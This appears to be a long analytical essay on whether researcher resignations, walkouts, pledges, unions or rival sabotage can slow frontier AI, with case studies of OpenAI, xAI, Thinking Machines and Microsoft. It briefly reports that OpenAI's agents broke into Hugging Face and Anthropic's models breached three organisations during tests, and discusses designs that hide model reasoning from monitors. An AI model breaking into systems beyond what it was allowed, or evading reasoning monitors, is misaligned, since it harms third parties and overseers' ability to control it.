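If rivals have so much to fear, we might expect them to have started sabotaging AI projects already. MIRI asks why there have been no visible threats or sabotage against AI progress beyond export controls. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing the writer Robert Wright, suggested that America's rivals may expect to gain more from spying than from sabotage. They may also not believe that superintelligence is near, or they may have acted in secret. The known and alleged cases of sabotage at AI companies involve employees, and none is a proven attack by a state. The absence of a visible attack is evidence against the idea that MAIM already governs how states behave, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if a recursion were plainly under way.

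Attacks on data centres have become easier to imagine. Iranian attacks during the conflict in the Gulf hit "a handful of data centers", according to ThreatBeat. It cites an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars see the start of a broader strategic shift. Still, striking a data centre during a war is a much smaller step than striking one in the United States or China in peacetime to hold back AI.

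*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, predicts that the United States would consider sabotage too. It describes a scenario in which China pulls ahead and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and it says Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same if his country were falling behind.

Some of their critics would rather make such attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), another RAND proposal, also relies on making the AI industry more resilient, and explicitly does not aim to restrict the pace of progress. MIRI's essay would instead draw the red line much earlier, at the advanced chip factories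 and large concentrations of chips that frontier AI requires. Foreign governments could monitor those more easily than a lab's research, but enforcing such a line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for as long as it held.

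## The view that researchers can slow AI by quitting or refusing work

The people who work at an AI lab can slow it down by resigning, refusing a project, or agreeing with colleagues at other labs to walk out together. Unlike a foreign government, they don't have to break in, and they can act openly without damaging anything.

Quitting or refusing work would slow AI as a whole only if few people can do frontier research, enough of them stop at the same time, their labs can't replace them, and rival labs don't do the work instead. If the first three conditions hold but the last doesn't, a walkout delays the labs it hits, but their rivals soon advance the frontier.

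### How the idea developed

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence but had hardly considered slowing down dangerous AI. She thought the words "slow down" made them picture terrorism or industrial sabotage, so they dropped the subject. The methods she listed were more mundane, and included cutting the supply of chips, changing what journals publish, and organising researchers to collectively refuse work they think could kill everyone.

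Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and hardly anyone in any country tries to clone humans. Progress can also stall when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are good evidence that technologies can be held back despite commercial pressure, but weaker evidence that a lab's own staff could do it, since the DNA researchers didn't work for companies that had spent tens of billions of dollars on the technology.

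Others had already proposed persuading researchers at the leading labs to stop their work, much as a country might try to persuade a rival's nuclear scientists to quit. Critics worried that if strangers accused researchers of hastening the apocalypse, those researchers would ignore the next person who raised the subject, even someone with a better argument.

A gentler plan was to recruit capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, into safety research. One critic pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended the NeurIPS conference in 2019, and that several prominent researchers had heard the arguments about extinction from AI at length without changing their minds. A supporter answered that fewer than 1,000 people were really advancing general capabilities, few enough to talk to. But moving researchers from capabilities to safety helps safety research much more than it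 slows AI. In a hypothetical case with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, moving 100 people from capabilities to safety would double the safety field and shrink the capabilities field by 1%.

### Whether the right people would stop

By 2026 the best researchers had bargaining power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

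Many of the most vocal protesters, however, work on safety. A lab that loses safety researchers can train its next model just as fast, or faster if they had been raising objections. Jacob Coxon was a bigger loss to model training because he had spent years on pretraining.

Researchers also find it hard to act together. Someone who quits alone gives up her salary and delays her lab very little, so she may stay even if she and most of her colleagues would prefer to stop. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge to address this. Each signer would promise to step away from capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab had signed. Until then, the organisers would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signers at each lab, without identifying the labs. The paper suggests including OpenAI,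 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and leaves N and K open.

Suppose N is 100 researchers and K is six months, and all 100 signers come from one lab with 500 capabilities researchers. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the signers are average and progress depends only on headcount, the lab works at 80% of its normal speed while they are away. It makes 4.8 months' progress in six months, a loss of about five weeks. If the remaining staff and their AI agents make up half of the missing work, the lab loses less than three weeks. If the signers include the people who direct the largest training runs, and the lab drops to half speed, it loses three months. The pledge would therefore slow the lab much more if its 100 signers included those people than if it attracted a few more average researchers.

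It would also take effect only if all seven labs reached the threshold. If six labs had 300 signers each and DeepSeek had 40, 1,840 people would have signed and nobody would stop. The rule protects signers from risking their jobs while a rival carries on, but it gives the least willing lab a veto. That lab could well be Chinese, because the author expects Chinese researchers to face more government scrutiny, and perhaps consequences worse than losing their jobs.

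Signers at American labs would take risks too. Those on visas such as the H-1B would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if their lab fired them. The organisers would also need to check where each signer works without the employer finding out, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do that. The tally might be useful even if it never reached the threshold. It could show governments how many researchers were willing to risk something to slow AI, which they can't tell from an open letter.

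### Alexander's case for a union

In November 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that employees who want to stay and fight can organise without a formally recognised union, because American law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers. A company can't fire them for planning demands together or for striking over working conditions. He suggested organising first around recursive self-improvement, since it threatens researchers' own jobs and might worry colleagues who don't fear extinction. Employees who strike over something unrelated to their working conditions can be fired, but Alexander doubted that a lab would fire dozens of people worth tens of millions of dollars each.

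He also thinks employees could make agreements that their employers can't. Companies that agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, and The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the labs fear this. Negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. In Alexander's example, OpenAI tells its staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will build one otherwise. OpenAI's staff then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike over the same design. If they would, neither company has to worry that the other will build it first.

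Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model. He hopes that governments would adopt and extend such a deal, so the staff's agreement would work mostly by prompting governments to act.

Technology workers have won disputes with their employers before. Kate Andrias recalls in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that after Google staff campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, Google announced it would not renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified military work, but Garrison Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful use". Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May, a first for a frontier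 lab, partly because of military work. The success over Maven is a limited precedent for slowing AI, because a company gives up far less by dropping one contract than by delaying its main model.

### Replacements and rivals

A lab whose staff go on strike can legally hire replacements, as Alexander admits. But most people with the right experience work for its competitors. A strike at several labs would therefore be harder to break than a strike at one, because the potential replacements would be on strike too.

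AI may also soon be able to replace researchers who leave. Alexander thinks recursive self-improvement could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027, and Lovely also argues that researchers are working to make themselves unnecessary. Junior staff would probably lose their bargaining power before senior researchers, but senior researchers probably have the most stock to lose.

Rival labs may be the biggest obstacle to slowing AI this way. In May, a reader commenting on the pledge compared the labs on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's best model scored 160, and the best models from Meta and xAI, two labs he didn't trust, scored 155 and 154. He estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind and concluded that a year-long pause would need the help of people at xAI.

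The arithmetic supports him. If every lab ahead of xAI stopped for a year and xAI, five months behind, kept its pace, the frontier would be delayed by only five months. By the end of the walkout, xAI would be seven months ahead of the labs that stopped.

### The case for staying

*Do you work at an AI lab?* urges lab employees to quit. One commenter, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, replied that a lab would probably replace him with someone almost as good at research who cared far less about the danger. He would prefer that concerned staff stay until many of them can try to persuade their bosses to pause.

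Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a dangerous training run. If 20 of them quit, the share who would object falls from 30% to 12.5%. If the lab then hires 20 people who wouldn't object, it has 100 researchers again and the share falls to 10%. The protest has delayed the lab briefly and removed most of the people who might have stopped something worse.

This is a strong argument against quitting quietly but a weaker one for staying, because it depends on the objectors one day using their position. They may not have that position for long if Alexander is right about automation. Someone who keeps waiting for a better moment to object also keeps helping the lab.

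Some researchers might stay and refuse only the work they consider harmful. A commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* expects that a lab would sideline such a researcher rather than fire him and make him a martyr. The commenter thinks current employees can protest more effectively than outsiders, but that quitting loudly, as Coxon did, is probably more effective still.

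Outsiders also depend on people inside the labs for information. When Coxon said that lab staff really fear extinction, two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of what he said, Fortune (2026) reports. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. Their support was more credible because they still worked there and had something to lose. If they had resigned with Coxon, Anthropic could have dismissed them all as former employees, and outsiders would have had fewer people to ask about its next model.

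Another worry is that if a careful lab slows down, a less careful one will take the lead. Grace listed this objection in 2022 and credited it to an earlier post by Alexander, who by 2026 was putting lab staff in touch with organisers. A lab that stops building new models may also lose its chance to do safety research on them. *A frontier AI company should shut down* replies that such a company could spend its entire budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out, and that much of this research doesn't need a frontier model. But only the people who control the company can make that choice, since researchers who quit leave its money and chips behind.

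### The case against slowing AI at all

Many people think delay would be a mistake even if it worked. The heads of the labs promise cures for deadly diseases and faster scientific progress, and they warn that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). President Trump called the push for a slowdown a hoax that would help China. Grace lists other objections, including that advanced AI might reduce other threats to human survival, and that researchers may do their most useful safety work just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case an early delay gains little.

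Some opponents of a slowdown reject the fear behind it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world but offer no standard argument that they could answer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* does give a simple argument for more time. Researchers need it at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity, and if they run out at any stage, they fail.

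A rough calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a month's delay would mean 500,000 more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be one in 1,600.

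Even someone who expects enormous benefits from AI should accept a month's delay if it makes extinction slightly less likely. People mostly disagree about whether a delay would have that effect. Those who consider the danger imaginary think a delay gains nothing, and a delay caused by careful researchers leaving their labs could even raise the risk.

### A letter and a resignation

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 people signed. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That would mean the labs had about 14,000 to 17,000 employees. Her guess doesn't cover how many of the signers a lab would struggle to replace.

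Fortune (2026) reports that the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, as saying that labs must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The signers did not threaten to stop work, so signing was a much smaller commitment than the conditional pledge, under which people would risk their jobs.

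Coxon gave up more when he left Anthropic in September, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and his resignation post drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). "Jacob took the group chat public," a former colleague wrote in a message quoted by The Irish Times. Employees at several labs met to organise, and some urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and that Saturday Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace.

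Coxon probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened. But the executives also had other reasons to say what they did. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman had also already said that labs might have to pace development.

Staff can point to clearer results in politics. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California, though neither required a lab to stop training. Employees say they helped change the company's approach, while OpenAI says its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and both may be right.

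### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

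Korbak and Balesni had been arguing against designs that would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Researchers currently read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and these designs would leave them much less of it to read. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

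They also say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI told Korbak that the reason was how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, so talking to its staff was his job. OpenAI told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and told Wang that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says she did so by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes.

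OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, but did not say what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement, in which they say the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI has never fired anyone for that.

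Alexander writes that the accusations "now seem to be false", which goes further than the public evidence. OpenAI may hold evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. But a company that had fired people for dissent would have good reason to deny it, and the varying explanations make OpenAI's account harder to believe. Labs do fire people over suspected leaks. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its safety team.

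Whatever the reason, organising staff is now harder. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The case also counts somewhat against Alexander's view that labs can't afford to fire dissenters, since OpenAI dismissed three well-known researchers at once during a public argument about safety. But Alexander had dozens of researchers in mind, and OpenAI didn't need these three to train its next model.

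### Whether any of this changed a schedule

The disputes continued into November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who know about the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

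Both companies answered that they were prepared to go more slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. That delay is the clearest schedule change in these disputes, but Anthropic didn't say how long it lasted or attribute it to pressure from staff. OpenAI's training pauses earlier in the year followed incidents involving its own agents. No public evidence shows that a resignation, a refusal to work or a threat to strike caused Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's pauses. Wright reports that both companies have continued to train increasingly powerful systems.

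Even if staff persuaded the labs to stop releasing frontier models, research might not slow. One option under discussion is to keep these models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. The labs could then still use their best models to develop the next ones, while outsiders would find it harder to tell how far the labs had progressed. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

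## What turmoil inside labs did to their release schedules

Any delay caused by turmoil is easiest to see when a lab misses a release date it had announced, but labs rarely announce such dates. OpenAI, xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Microsoft all lost senior AI researchers between 2023 and 2026. Of these, only OpenAI and xAI had announced a date that the turmoil could have made them miss, and OpenAI's date was for an online store.

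### The GPT Store

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI let users build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. Altman told the company's developer conference that a store for GPTs would open that month, according to Gizmodo. The board removed him on 17 November. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. On 30 November OpenAI told people building GPTs by email to expect the store early in 2024.

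The email's only explanation for the delay was that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy!" Bloomberg took this to mean Altman's removal and return, and The Decoder presumed the same in *OpenAI delays GPT store, but "other great updates" will come sooner*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023), OpenAI was also still improving GPTs in response to customers' comments, which is another possible cause.

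The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024, about six weeks late. The crisis over Altman's firing probably explains part of the delay, since OpenAI's executives spent much of late November settling who would run the company. But Altman had allowed less than four weeks to open a marketplace, and OpenAI could have missed that deadline even without the crisis.

Whether the crisis delayed OpenAI's research matters more, but there is almost no evidence either way, because the company had announced no date for its next large model. When the crisis began, GPT-4 was in its ninth month at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus didn't pass it for another 15 weeks. If OpenAI was about to release something better, any delay during those weeks also held back the frontier.

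A mass walkout would have hurt OpenAI far more than it would have slowed frontier AI development. Microsoft had offered jobs to all the staff who were threatening to leave, and it already supplied OpenAI's chips and had rights to its models, so most of them could have continued much the same work there.

### OpenAI's exits in early 2026

Two years later, OpenAI's schedule seems to have caused departures. Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests in late 2025, and in December Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report based on ten current and former employees, describes how the company moved resources from long-term research to the language models behind the chatbot. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those working on anything other than language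 models often got none, or too few to test their ideas.

Jerry Tworek, the vice-president of research who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years. He had wanted more chips and staff for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought the existing design was more promising, and the two reached a stand-off. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic the same month. The economist Tom Cunningham had already left and had suggested that his team was drifting from impartial research towards promoting the company. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term research still used most of OpenAI's computing power.

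The turmoil doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's main models. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February, and by June its GPT-5.5 Pro was level with the best model from any lab. The change of priorities that drove Tworek out may even have helped, since it gave the language models more chips. But OpenAI may have lost progress on continual learning, and if that turns out to matter, the loss could amount to a year. Continual learning had no release date, so the delay wouldn't show up in the release schedule.

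### xAI's founders and Grok 5

xAI comes closest to a measurable case, because Elon Musk likes to announce dates. He founded the company in 2023 with 11 others. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counts six of them gone by 11 February 2026, along with at least six other researchers in the preceding few weeks. The remaining five left in the next seven weeks, and The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) names Ross Nordeen as the last.

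Meanwhile, xAI was supposed to be finishing Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* gives Musk's two dates for it. The dates of the models that came out instead are from PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) and Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

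| Date | Founders who left | Plans and releases |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic, to OpenAI | |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Musk promises Grok 5 by the end of the year |
| November 2025 | | Musk promises Grok 5 by the end of March 2026 |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | |
| 9–10 February 2026 | Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | |
| Mid-February to late March 2026 | The other five | The second date passes without Grok 5 |
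| 9 July 2026 | | Grok 4.5 due for public release |
| 12 August 2026 | | Grok 4.6 |
| 21 September 2026 | | Grok 4.7 |

By June, outsiders did not know when Grok 5 would appear, and Grok 4 scored below models from more than ten competitors, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* (roughly "the forgotten question amid the hype"). In mid-August the company's flagship was still a version of Grok 4, which put Grok 5 at least seven months behind the first release date Musk gave and four months behind the second.

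The departures can't explain all of the delay. Musk had already postponed the release once by November 2025, when only three founders had left over a period of more than a year. The eight who left in the first three months of 2026 could have contributed only to the second postponement. Wu had led the reasoning team and Ba research and safety, so a delay after they left would be unsurprising.

But xAI was also changing in other ways. SpaceX bought it at the start of February, and the merger changed who reported to whom. Musk then said that xAI hadn't had the right structure and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up. He had already described some of the exits as his decision. In a post quoted by Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026), he said that the company's growth had "required parting ways with some people". If he removed people because he was unhappy with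 their progress, slow progress was at least as much a cause of the departures as a result of them. Yang left because of Lyme disease, and Vahid Kazemi, who worked on audio models, left because he found it boring that every lab was building the same thing.

### What else went wrong at xAI

xAI's computers offer another explanation for the late model. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that SpaceX had planned to train its next Grok across three linked data-centre sites near Memphis. 卜, in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (roughly "the puzzle of SpaceX's rented computing explained"), gives the details. Colossus 1, the oldest site, was more than ten miles from the other two, and signals took too long to travel between them over ageing network equipment. It also held several generations of Nvidia chips. Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, so the fast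 ones spent much of their time waiting for the slow ones.

Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article, cites The Information's estimate that Colossus did useful calculations at about 11% of its theoretical speed, compared with about 40% at rival labs. At those rates, a training run that took a rival three months would take xAI nearly 11 months on the same chips, long enough to account for the whole delay to Grok 5. The comparison is rough, because SpaceX has since moved Grok's training to newer sites with more uniform chips, and nobody outside the company knows how much of Grok 5's training depended on Colossus.

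The departures may also have caused some of the gap between 11% and 40%, because a lab needs experienced people to run a huge cluster of mismatched chips. Kosic had overseen xAI's infrastructure before he went to OpenAI, and people who worked on training systems were among those who left in early 2026.

Whatever delayed Grok 5 almost certainly didn't delay the frontier, because xAI was about five months behind the leading labs in May 2026. Its troubles may even have helped one of them. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). According to *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* (Tom's Hardware), the site has more than 220,000 chips, and Anthropic wanted them mainly to serve Claude's customers. Old and new chips can work side by side for this purpose, because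 each customer's request needs only a few chips. Anthropic could then keep more of its other chips for research.

Musk still wants xAI to catch up. In August he told the staff of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report by The Information summarised in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). But in November SpaceX laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. By then SpaceX earned more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). That gives SpaceX a commercial reason to train fewer models of its own, however many researchers it has.

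### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in about ten months. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, according to Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026). Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz. Reports that two more researchers were leaving came a day later. Lilian Weng left in July after what Ramesh (2026) describes in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* as months of severe illness.

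The company had released one product, Tinker, in October 2025, and had not indicated when it would offer a widely available model. In June 2026 it previewed what it calls interaction models (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). The eight months between Tinker and the preview might include a delay, but nobody can tell without an earlier plan to compare them with. The preview came 16 months after the company's launch. Anthropic took much longer to release its first public product, and nobody thinks departures delayed it.

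Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, give several reasons why people might leave a company like Murati's. Bigger labs pay more cash, their shares are easier to sell, and they get chips first because they buy so many. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the staff said unclear product plans had frustrated some of them, though the company had since dealt with that. A shortage of chips or an unclear plan would slow a lab even if everybody stayed, so a late product would be poor evidence that the departures caused the delay.

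Murati replaced Zoph the same day with Soumith Chintala, who already worked at the lab. This filled the post but couldn't replace Zoph's working relationships with the colleagues who left with him. Losing several founders together may also put off investors, and a young lab that raises less money can rent fewer chips. Any resulting delay would appear a year or more later and look like a shortage of computing power.

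### Microsoft's AI Frontiers

In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people, from its research division to Microsoft AI, the much larger organisation that builds the company's models. The group had made AutoGen, a tool for getting AI agents to work together, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) writes that he left because the new management believed in scaling and was "aggressively not research". He says all the other founding leaders came to a similar conclusion.

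Langford names no product that the break-up delayed, but he complains that Microsoft will neglect ideas that could make models cheaper. One is a design that runs information through parts of a model repeatedly. He says experiments at ByteDance suggest that a version of it might match an ordinary model of twice the size. If he is right, the reorganisation could lead Microsoft to waste chips for years even if it meets every release date. Progress at the frontier would suffer less, since ByteDance has evidently tried the idea too.

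Langford is also describing a dispute that he lost. Mint reports that Microsoft has not replied publicly, and that the group's web page says it continues frontier research within Microsoft AI. The merger could even save time, because Langford knew of at least four separate efforts in Microsoft's research division to build the software for producing models.

Microsoft AI had other researchers to call on. In March it hired three senior people from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. In a memo that month, quoted by The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*, its head, Mustafa Suleyman, promised world-class models "over the next 5 years", which is loose enough to be a very hard promise to break.

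### How to look for a delay

When a lab has announced no release dates, its models can be compared with its earlier rate of improvement. Suppose a lab releases a model every four months, and each scores 5 points more on the ECI than the one before, or 15 points a year, which is roughly the frontier's recent pace. If its January model scores 140, the next would be due to score 145 in May. If the lab then loses three months' work, it can release the 145-point model in August, or it can release a model in May that scores 3.75 points less, at 141.25. Detecting the delay requires checking both dates and scores, because only one of them changes in each case.

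Epoch AI's scores should reveal a three-month delay, but they are too imprecise to reveal a three-week one. Epoch recalculates the scores as results come in, and this alone can move a score by as much as one point, or 24 days of progress. It has given OpenAI's o1 both 142.3 and 142.7, for example. The margin of error on o1's score is equivalent to about five weeks of progress in either direction. If two models have independent errors of that size, a comparison between them is uncertain by about seven weeks in either direction.

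A lab's best public score also rises in steps, as it releases new models. The day before a release, that score may be four months old and 5 points lower than it will be the next day, so measuring the lab then would show a delay that didn't exist. It is fairer to compare one release with another.

Before blaming departures for even a clear shortfall, we need to compare it with competitors' schedules and the lab's own record. If competitors that lost nobody slowed down in the same months, the cause is probably something all the labs share, such as a shortage of chips. Musk had missed a date for Grok 5 before most of his co-founders left, so he might well have missed the next one if they had all stayed.

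### OpenAI's exits of 2024

OpenAI is the best lab for testing whether turmoil affects release schedules, because it lost several senior people in 2024 and released leading models before and after they left. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left in mid-May with Jan Leike. The two had led a team working on how to control future superintelligent AI. John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic in August. Mira Murati resigned on 25 September, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Zoph, then a vice-president of research.

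The releases show no obvious gap. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, its first reasoning models, and took the ECI record. It set further records with o1 in December and o3 in April 2025.

Very little of this evidence shows whether the September exits slowed OpenAI, though. The company released o1-preview 13 days before them and o1 only ten weeks after, so most of the work on o1 must have been done before the exits. The gap between records then grew from 12 weeks to 19, but this doesn't show that research slowed, because OpenAI had a working version of o3 within three months of the resignations and published its test results in December. The company took another four months to release the model.

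The May departures could have affected o1-preview, which OpenAI released four months later. But Leike worked on safety, and Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had already been directing research, so OpenAI kept the people who were running the project.

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, eight months after o1. Over that longer period, OpenAI's best score rose 7.7 points, while a rate of 15 points a year would have added about 10. That shortfall equals eight weeks of progress at the faster rate, so the departures might have delayed OpenAI by that long.

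The eight-week estimate is uncertain. Errors in the two scores could account for about seven of those weeks, and the shortfall is only six weeks if the normal rate is 14 points a year, Epoch AI's more recent estimate. If the comparison extends to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, OpenAI gained 24.7 points in 21 months, almost exactly 14 a year, so it either made up the lost time or never lost any. GPT-5 also set a record when it came out, so no competitor had scored higher by then, although some may have been catching up.

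The same figures make a very large delay unlikely. If the departures had permanently set OpenAI back six months, Astra should have scored about 7 points below the trend, unless something else made up the difference.

### How a real delay could stay hidden

More computing power may well have offset the departures. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is roughly triple that of 2025. A lab with three times the chips can run more experiments and train larger models, so it might stay on trend while making worse decisions. In that case, the departures would still have slowed OpenAI compared with how fast it could have moved with its old staff and its new chips, but nobody can observe that faster pace.

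Work already under way also hides the damage at first. A researcher who leaves in September has already helped choose the design of the model that comes out in December. Her absence affects her colleagues' later choices, which may not reach customers for a year. By then the lab will have hired new people and bought more chips, so no one can separate the effect of her absence from the other possible causes of a slowdown.

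Labs can also absorb a delay without telling anyone. A lab that normally finishes a model two months before release can lose six weeks and still release on time, with two weeks to spare. That might mean less safety testing or less room to absorb the next delay. A lab can also release a model under a different name than it had planned. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July, and outsiders don't know whether the company originally meant to call that model Grok 5.

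### The pauses of 2026

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic ordered in 2026 are a useful check on all this because the companies said what they stopped and why. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI ordered a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

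Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A departure that delayed a lab by two weeks would set it back about 0.6 points on the ECI, far too little to detect. Even the interruptions that the companies themselves announced had no visible effect on the index. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, and it scored slightly above the long-term trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

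If losing a senior researcher slowed a whole lab by 8%, the upper estimate for how much a scientist's death slowed their coauthors, the lab would take 25 weeks to lose as much progress as in a complete two-week halt. During OpenAI's August pause, other research went on and staff could prepare experiments to run afterwards, so it wasn't a complete halt. When a pause ends, a lab has the same people and chips as before, whereas a lab that loses a researcher has to find another one.

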